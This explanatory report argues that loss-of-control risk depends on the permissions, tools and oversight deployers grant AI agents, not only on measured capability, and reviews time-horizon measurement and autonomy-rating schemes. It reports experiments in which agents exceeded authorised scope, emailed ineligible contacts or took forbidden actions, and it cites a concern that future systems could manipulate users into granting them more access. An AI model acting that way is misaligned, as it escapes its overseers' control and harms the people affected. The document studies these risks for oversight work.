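# Tracking how much autonomy AI deployers grant, instead of model capability alone, when assessing loss-of-control risk

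## What autonomy risk assessments measure, and what they leave out

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that people will no longer be able to reliably direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In most assessments of this risk, testers equip a model well, give it difficult tasks and record how much it can finish alone. A second approach is to examine how much the people and organisations that deploy models let those models do, with what access and under whose supervision. The two approaches can diverge sharply for the same model, because removing supervision gives the model more autonomy without changing its test score.

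### Agents, developers and deployers

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can run a program, edit a file, search the web or send an email, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Each piece of software an agent can use this way is a tool, and each request to use one is a tool call. The model produces a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next call. This loop continues until the task ends or a person steps in.

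Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare definitions from two companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence from the user and Anthropic's emphasizes who chooses the method, so readers cannot tell from the word "agent" alone how much freedom a system has. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

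Both the developer and the deployer shape what an AI agent does. The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or a freelance programmer with a subscription, puts it to work. A developer that uses its own model in-house is also a deployer, and some of the most consequential uses of AI are of this kind. Deployers decide where the system runs, what it can reach and what it may do there. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call two of these choices affordances and permissions, terms that recur in the field. Affordances are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are the authorisations to use them, such as whether an agent with access to a company's email account may send a message before a person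 has read it.

### How testers obtain a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomous capability is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. They generally get the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents. In the original 2025 study, according to a summary on the blog emptysqua.re, they were paid extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR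 uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed when checking that the task worked.

The models then attempt the same tasks. METR combines each model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop of model calls, and runs it six times on every task, for about 1,000 runs per model. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by a trick, and re-score them.

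The last step is a curve. METR fits a logistic function that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, with length on a logarithmic scale. In its simplest form, for a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half at *t* = *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

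The 50% figure is a success rate across tasks of a given length, and a model's odds on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the figures stand

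According to the summary on emptysqua.re, horizons doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Growth has since sped up, and the measurements have become much less certain. Metavert's reading of METR's data puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the specific number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

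METR (2026) tried to keep its task suite from saturating by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January revision. Within weeks the new suite was nearly saturated too, meaning that the best models solved most of it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a value of "at least 16 hours", and on the same day posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR gave three mutually incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust.

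The newest revision dates from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which success is a matter of judgment. Capabilities that a computer can check still grow exponentially. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

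Outside statisticians have tested METR's time-horizon method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore looks more reliable than any single horizon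 estimate, which makes it harder to tie a precaution to a particular number of hours.

### What the figure does not contain

Some of the gaps concern capability itself. METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research task that an AI can accomplish. It relies largely on figures from inside AI companies, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The October figure is modest beside a horizon of 16 hours or more, but the rise since March means Naam's case is stronger on what agents can do now than on the trend.

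Better tests could close that gap, but they would still leave out the circumstances in which people use the model. METR says on its own page that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. METR chooses the tools, and the agent works in a test environment with a limit on time and text. These conditions must stay fixed for a fair comparison between models, but in actual use they vary between deployers. Suppose that two firms buy access to the same model. One has it write code in an isolated copy of its systems, and an engineer reads every change. The other gives it the password to the live customer database and lets it work overnight. The model's time horizon is the same in both firms, but a mistake at the second could do more damage before anyone notices.

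How useful a 50% success rate is depends on supervision. According to a passage posted with Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, succeeding at 16-hour tasks half the time is transformative if a person checks the output and throws away the failures, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer.

Fuller assessments than the time horizon have a similar limit. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary, METR neither verified compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies nor assessed the model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims match what people intend). METR has since investigated further inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*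 (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is also exploring tests of propensity, which measure whether a model would take catastrophic actions in practice, as opposed to whether it could. Propensity is still a property of the model, and no test of the model can show who uses it, with which permissions or under what supervision.

METR's chart was never a risk estimate, so none of this is a fault in it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Readers make a mistake when they treat it as though it did.

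### What it means to lose control

Part of the difficulty is that "loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Stix and colleagues reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ on basic points. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy proposal, describes a future system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact, which makes capability the deciding factor. A report by the research organisation RAND describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Oversight can fail in this sense because the system is highly capable or because people have stopped monitoring it.

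Two broadly backed definitions of loss of control differ on recovery. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks to be assessed. On the reading of Stix and colleagues, its definition does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Both definitions fit the general idea that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. But if an agent kept altering a power company's settings for three days while staff tried to shut it out, and they succeeded on the fourth, the incident could count as a loss of control under the Code. It would be hard to count under the report, because the staff did regain control.

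Stix and colleagues propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They derived the three classes from only 12 scenarios in the literature, used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. The classes are more useful for describing events than for measuring them, but they do include the smaller events, which are the ones assessors have some chance of observing.

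### Granted and exercised autonomy

The autonomy a system is granted can differ from the autonomy it exercises. Granted autonomy is how far a deployer allows the system to act without human approval or review. Exercised autonomy is how far the system actually acts without human involvement, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to manage its appointments. The manager lets it move bookings on its own but wants to approve every message to a patient, and these limits define its granted autonomy. In a quiet week, the agent moves two bookings and otherwise waits for approvals, so it exercises less autonomy than it was granted. In a busy week, it finds that the booking system automatically notifies patients whenever a note changes, and it starts using these notices to contact them without approval. It then exercises more autonomy than the manager granted, although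 no setting has changed and the manager may not know.

Agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope in tests. After a July 2026 incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures come from a single evaluation, reported in OpenAI's own launch announcement for Astra, so the zero is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. The 48% is enough to show that a record of permissions would not by itself reveal what a system does.

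Grants of autonomy also change over time, usually in small steps. The dental manager approves three hundred messages, finds nothing wrong with them, and lets the agent send the routine ones unread. Later the manager lets it issue refunds under a certain sum. Then the weekly check lapses because it never turned up a problem. The model and its time horizon may stay the same throughout. People may be able to lose control through a series of decisions like these, each reasonable to the person who made it, which raises the question of whether risk assessments should track the decisions as well as the model.

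## Why delegation choices might be the better thing to track

The argument for tracking what people delegate to AI systems has four premises:

1. An AI system needs access and authority to do harm, as well as ability.
2. Deployers supply the access and the authority.
3. Deployers vary widely in how much of both they give the same model.
4. Assessors can observe these choices now, and deployers can change them now.

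If this is true, an assessor who knows only a model's test results is missing much of the risk, including the part that someone could reduce this week. That is enough reason to track delegation alongside capability. Prioritizing delegation over capability also requires evidence that capability is a poor guide to that risk, which researchers at Apollo Research have tried to show.

### Access and authority as well as ability

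The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, gives three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. For instance, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself to new machines that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the chatbot runs on a highly capable model.

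In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They gave five models routine jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset, and always left an authorised way to finish. They varied the urgency of the job, whether the agent could still see the operator's restrictions, and whether a forbidden action, such as deleting messages, was technically possible. Restrictions can disappear during a long job because the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, which may keep the goal but omit the restrictions.

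Over 1,200 runs, no agent caused an unauthorised effect when the forbidden action was impossible. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers counted only effects that occurred. When the action was possible and the restrictions were missing, the rate of unauthorised effects reached 55%, and in ten further kinds of work it was 62%. The researchers then repeated those ten with the restrictions restored and the forbidden action still available, and the rate fell to zero. Access was therefore necessary but not sufficient for harm in these tests. However, zero in 250 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which would be a lot for a deployer that runs thousands of jobs a day.

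Few other experiments can show how much of the risk comes from access. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that few tests distinguish attempts that the environment blocked from those it allowed. An agent that does damage in 5% of runs may seldom try to, or it may try constantly and usually be stopped by the environment.

### One model, different deployers

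Deployers can choose to give a system less autonomy than its capabilities allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a working system in which one agent passes requests to others that look for gaps in data, analyse logs and carry out repairs. Its operators run it one autonomy level below what is technically feasible, because unsupervised jobs to fill in missing data can corrupt the systems that depend on that data.

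*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for regulating access to AI, rates systems partly by how autonomously they act, arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) measured how much one model's behaviour can vary when a firm changes only its configuration.

The firm was a simulated Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts, only 14 of whom were eligible for a quarterly update by email. A simulated manager sent the agent six messages over a working day, pressing it to reach more people. In one configuration, the agent's standing instructions named the three conditions that a recipient had to meet. In the other, they said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The agent emailed people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs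 with the conditions and in 13 of 15 without them, and in the worst run it reached 220 people. (The abstract gives 2 in 15 for the fuller instructions, which matches a milder version with three messages.)

Fifteen runs each is not many, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A bigger problem is that both configurations had the same tools, so the comparison shows that a deployer's instructions matter but does not measure the effect of access. The evidence on access comes from a separate result in the same study. When Voroshilov changed the search tool so that it could not return ineligible contacts, the unlawful emails stopped, with no other control in place.

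The firm's records made a difference too. With one set of contacts, the agent ignored the rule on investor status but followed the rule on consent. With another, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs. Two firms could therefore give the same agent the same instructions and break different laws, which no test of the model alone would have predicted. These results come from a small simulation by a single author. They show that risk can vary greatly for one model, but measuring how much real deployers vary would require usage records.

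### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues set out the fullest version of the approach in November 2025, for people who make deployment decisions. They separate factors intrinsic to an AI system (its capabilities and propensities) from three extrinsic ones: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They recommend acting on the extrinsic factors, and reviewing the decisions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

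Deployment context means a particular use in a particular setting. An army might use one AI system to transcribe archive documents and another to help select targets. The setting is the same, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and complexity or a lack of time to respond would make it likely to spread. Their candidates are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The evidence for this list is thin. Infrastructure and the military are included because each featured in two of their 12 scenarios, and AI research because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it.

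They advise deployers to decide first whether a context is high-stakes. In either case, deployers should then look for ways a failure could cascade through connected systems, using threat modelling and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they advise against deployment whatever the benefits.

For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it. If it does, the deployer should think through every action the affordance makes possible, including harmful ones. For example, an agent that can open cloud computing accounts can allocate resources to itself. The deployer should then use permissions to narrow the affordance.

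Deployers should grant an agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. They should also weigh the benefit of each extra permission against the oversight people give up. For example, an agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without the user knowing. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions.

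The framework's example is an agent that manages an email inbox. The proposed affordances are the email system, the internet, and the user's calendar and files. The proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The agent doesn't need internet access to answer emails. It doesn't need to delete them either, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. File access is riskier than it looks, since the agent could attach any document on the computer to an outgoing message. The user could limit the agent to one folder or approve each email before it goes out. The calendar could show only which hours are free. The framework's main attraction is that these restrictions require no new technology, although each one takes away something the user might have wanted.

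### The reasons for setting capabilities aside

Stix and colleagues say a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they set it aside because researchers disagree on three points.

Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter. The EU's Code of Practice and the 2025 International AI Safety Report both list deception, self-replication and a few others. The report adds persuasion, offensive hacking and several more, while the Code includes items closer to behaviours, such as seeking power.

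They also disagree about what the capabilities consist of. Autonomous replication and adaptation is on both lists, yet researchers dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself for this kind of risk to arise. The categories change too. Researchers at Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a system hides aims that its developers did not intend, with other forms of deception and persuasion, but treated it as a separate field a year later.

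Finally, nobody knows how much of any capability is too much. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Google DeepMind set one at having already substantially accelerated AI development. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control, and a model could reach one without reaching the other. Capabilities may also be dangerous only in combination, which separate thresholds would miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds no agreement among experts on which combination of capabilities, or what level of them, loss of control would require.

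Tests of how safely models behave do not yet solve this problem. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but an assessor could not have used them to tell which of the twelve models was safest.

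These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can set a capability threshold for loss of control today. They are weaker reasons to prefer tracking delegation, because nobody has a threshold for permissions either. The open questions Stix and colleagues list include which affordances and permissions high-stakes uses strictly need, and which metrics should decide that a context is high-stakes.

A deployer can make a system safer by withdrawing permissions the task does not need, even without knowing how much autonomy would be dangerous. It can do little about a model's capabilities except choose a different model. Delegation is therefore the better thing to change, but it may not be the better thing to measure, because comparing the risk at two deployers takes more than knowing that fewer permissions are safer.

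Using the framework's own checklist also requires knowledge of the model's capabilities. The checklist includes questions about which undesirable behaviours an affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system can manipulate its users. A deployer cannot answer either without testing the model or relying on somebody who has. Stix and colleagues rightly call their approach complementary.

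### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues do not expect the framework to work indefinitely, and they admit two weaknesses. First, restrictions make a system less useful, so the economic and strategic pressure to relax them will grow as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that deployers may cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. Second, more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant them more autonomy, or get around the limits themselves.

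Both weaknesses connect delegation to capability. There is more reason to trust a better model with access, and such a model may also be better at persuading people to grant it. How much autonomy a model is granted therefore depends partly on its capability, even though two deployers can grant the same model different amounts.

The expected end point is what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. They compare it to a fully assembled bomb that needs only a spark. People might create this state by handing over access under competitive pressure, or the system might create it by exploiting security flaws.

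Either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system fails, could trigger a loss of control. As an example of a malfunction, Stix and colleagues give a rare string of characters, usually spelled "SolidGoldMagikarp", that some older OpenAI models could not process properly. When users asked what it referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Nobody had predicted this, and Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such faults in advance. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. They conclude that a society in a state of vulnerability would probably face a loss of control eventually, unless it could hold off the threat indefinitely with monitoring, controls, limits on acceptable deployments and emergency plans.

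"Sooner or later" carries a lot of weight in this argument. If the chance of a triggering malfunction is *q* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

This does approach certainty as *n* grows, but how fast depends entirely on *q*. Reaching even odds takes 69 years at 1% a year and a little over three at 20%. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of *q*. Because it is difficult to prove a system safe, they apply the precautionary principle and assume it is unsafe. The principle is a reasonable rule for deciding what to prepare for, but it is not evidence about what will happen.

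The definition also requires "sufficient" capabilities, so nobody can tell whether society has reached a state of vulnerability without using the capability thresholds that the framework was designed to avoid.

### A worked example

A calculation shows how delegation could outweigh an improvement in the model. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model takes one harmful action in every 100,000. Deployer A has it carry out 100,000 actions a year, and A's reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones before they take effect. Deployer B has the same model carry out 1,000,000 actions a year, and B's reviewers catch 10%. Then a new model arrives that takes harmful actions half as often. B is pleased with it, so B expands to 4,000,000 actions a year and stops reviewing them.

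With *N* actions, a harmful-action rate of *p* and a share *c* caught in review, the expected number of uncaught harmful actions is

$$E = N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

| | Actions | Harmful actions expected | Share caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 100,000 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Deployer B | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Deployer B, new model | 4,000,000 | 20 | 0% | 20 |

A and B use the same model, but B's exposure is 90 times A's because B's model takes ten times as many actions and a share nine times as large gets past review. After the upgrade, B's model is half as likely to fail on each action, but B expects more than twice as many uncaught failures.

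Most of that increase comes from volume. If B had kept its weak review, it would expect 18 failures, so abandoning the review added only two. If B had adopted A's review, it would expect two failures, fewer than before the expansion. An assessor who recorded only whether B reviews its agent's actions would miss the effects of volume and review quality.

If the new model were ten times safer instead of twice as safe, B would expect four uncaught failures, and the upgrade would more than offset the expansion. To break even at nine failures, the new model would need an error rate about 4.4 times lower than the old model's. The example shows that expanded delegation can outweigh improvements in the model, but whether it does in practice depends on how fast deployers expand and how fast error rates fall.

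### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats its three factors as separate, but they are not. The rate *p* does not depend only on the model. In Voroshilov's simulation it changed with one sentence of instructions, and in the experiments by Ying and colleagues it changed with what a summary left out. The share caught, *c*, probably depends on volume. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A reviewer with ten times as many actions to check is unlikely to keep catching 90%. If anything, this strengthens the case for watching deployers, because their choices affect all three factors.

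Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes that number a poor guide to what happens in a typical year. If B's 20 failures are independent, B will notice about 20 every year and perhaps do something about them. Now suppose they all come from a single hidden fault, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and causes 2,000 harmful actions when it does. The expected number is still 20, but in 99 years out of 100 B sees no failures and so has reason to loosen its controls further.

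The same fault could appear at every deployer of the model at once. A's careful limits would protect A, but combining deployers' individual records from years without incidents would not reveal the shared danger. An assessor also needs to know how many important systems depend on one model, a fact about delegation that no deployer can see alone. Review failures can also be correlated. If A's reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions because 90% are obvious, they may catch none of the subtle ones. Stix and colleagues cite correlated unpredictability as a reason to take malfunctions seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions concern about correlated failures among interacting agents but calls the empirical evidence limited.

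The example also treats all harmful actions as equally serious. If B's 20 failures are newsletters sent to the wrong people and A runs part of a power grid, A's 0.1 may be the greater worry. Using deployment context to weight each failure by its likely damage would help.

No weighting would help if a catastrophe is a different kind of event from a small failure. Even twenty million misdirected emails do not add up to a loss of control over the power supply. A catastrophe may require several conditions at once, such as a system able to evade its operators, access to something critical, and a malfunction that sets it off. If one is missing, more of the others cannot make up for it. If all are present, a single deployment could be enough, even from a deployer with few actions and a good record. Stix and colleagues leave open which combinations of capabilities, propensities and extrinsic factors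 create a risk greater than the sum of its parts. They also leave open which small failures are early signs of larger ones, so a count like B's cannot yet be used even as a warning.

### Which premises survive

The strongest part of the argument is that an AI system needs access and authority, among other things, to cause harm, whether that harm is a misdirected email or a catastrophe. Deployers usually grant both, except when an agent takes access nobody gave it. Developers also influence what deployers grant, because they decide what their products make easy.

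Deployers may plausibly differ widely in how much autonomy they grant, and some experiments support this, but simulations cannot establish how large the differences are in practice. Deployers can change their choices today, but outsiders will find those choices harder to observe. The deployer in the email example can review its own settings in an afternoon, while an outside assessor would have to get a list of them from the deployer or infer them from the product.

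Delegation is better to track than capability only for some risks. For frequent, limited failures, the number of actions and the quality of review can matter more than a new model's improvement, as they do at B. For a catastrophe that only a sufficiently capable system could cause, tracking delegation shows where the exposure is, but an assessor still has to find out whether any model is that capable.

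## Rating the autonomy a system is given from its design

An assessor can rate how much autonomy an agent's design allows before the agent is used, based on its settings, tools and source code. Proposed methods differ in what they measure. Some measure only how involved the user is, others also include how much damage the agent could do, and one is based on the model's internals instead of the agent's settings. The same change to an agent can therefore alter one rating substantially without affecting another.

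### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The paper describes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps when called | A request or approval from the user before any action |
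| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit or take over at any point | Handover in both directions, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something risky | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set |
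| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | An emergency off-switch |

They illustrate all five levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When it is time to write the report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it, and a level 5 agent writes the report without asking.

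The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout. This is their case for calling autonomy a design decision, separable from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its tasks are simple. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has high autonomy and low agency. (Apollo's split between permissions and affordances is similar.)

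Deployers can separate autonomy from capability more easily when they restrict a model than when they give it more freedom. They can require a capable model to get approval before it acts, but removing that requirement from a weak model doesn't make it able to complete tasks. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

For loss of control, a bigger problem is that their "user" can be another AI agent. An agent could be at level 1, closely directed by a second agent, with no human involved. Neighbouring levels can also be nearly the same in practice. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 4 agent that can earn money as soon as somebody clicks "approve". Its risks are close to those of a level 5 agent that doesn't need approval.

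### How certificates would work

Feng and colleagues would use the levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

To get a certificate, the agent's developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment would invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change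 was small.

The proposed test is an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it passes, it is level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more help until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure's ratings still depend partly on capability. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and two coding agents both run without any approvals. One fixes 90% of the bugs alone and gets level 5. The other fixes 40% alone and reaches 80% only with a programmer's advice, so it gets level 3. A deployer who leaves both running overnight has granted them the same autonomy, and the level 3 agent will probably break more. The test does detect hard stops, since an agent that must wait for approval can't proceed in the first round. Otherwise it measures how much help an agent needs, while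 a certificate is meant to show how much human involvement the agent must accept. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the procedure.

A certificate also goes to whoever built the agent, and the deployer may be able to switch the approvals off. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agent products and includes only those at level 2 or above. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. That is sensible for a catalogue, but it describes the most a product allows, and a particular deployer may have chosen much less.

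### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents by reading their scaffold code instead of running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during a test. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. They piloted the method with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

Two of the attributes, *actions* and *environment*, make up impact. An agent that can only converse scores lower on actions, one with a fixed set of tools scores in the middle, and one that can run any code scores higher. An agent scores lower on environment if it works in a container (a sealed-off compartment on a computer) with limits on things like internet access and memory. It scores in the middle if it works in an ordinary container, and higher if it has direct access to both the machine and the internet.

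The other three make up oversight. *Orchestration* ranges from a fixed sequence of steps, to a flexible but finite sequence, to one with no set end. *Human in the loop* depends on whether the agent always consults a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never consults one. *Observability* depends on whether the system provides a dashboard or explanations for users, only logs, or none of these.

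Most scores come from a particular line of code. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and these values map directly onto the three scores. For actions, the inspector looks for the line that switches code execution off, and the agent scores higher if there isn't one. The researchers do not add the five scores together, so each application gets a profile instead of a single number.

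Of ten applications built on AutoGen, eight scored higher on actions, seven on environment and seven on human in the loop. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who chose those defaults strongly influenced how much autonomy the applications had. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container.

The human-in-the-loop score can be hard to assign. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that talks to a person while others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having this mixed design. Their rules give a mixed design the middle score, but they rated Dream Team higher and GraphRAG lower. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse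 click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they don't have an answer.

An inspector cannot tell from the code how the agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, how it will change its surroundings, or whether the person approving its actions understands what they are approving. Feng and colleagues similarly object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent, which their levels describe. Inspecting a commercial product also requires getting access to its code.

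### A risk score for banks

Banks keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, extend this practice to agents with a formula:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

Impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is a weighted count of the agent's tools. A tool that reads internal data counts as 0.5, one that reads external data as 1, one that makes reversible changes as 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade, as 5. *T* is capped at 20, so *R* can be at most 38.

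Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1 and face the heaviest testing before they may run, including attacks with malicious prompts. Those below 15.2 are in Tier 3 and need only a check on their outputs. Agents that score in between are in Tier 2.

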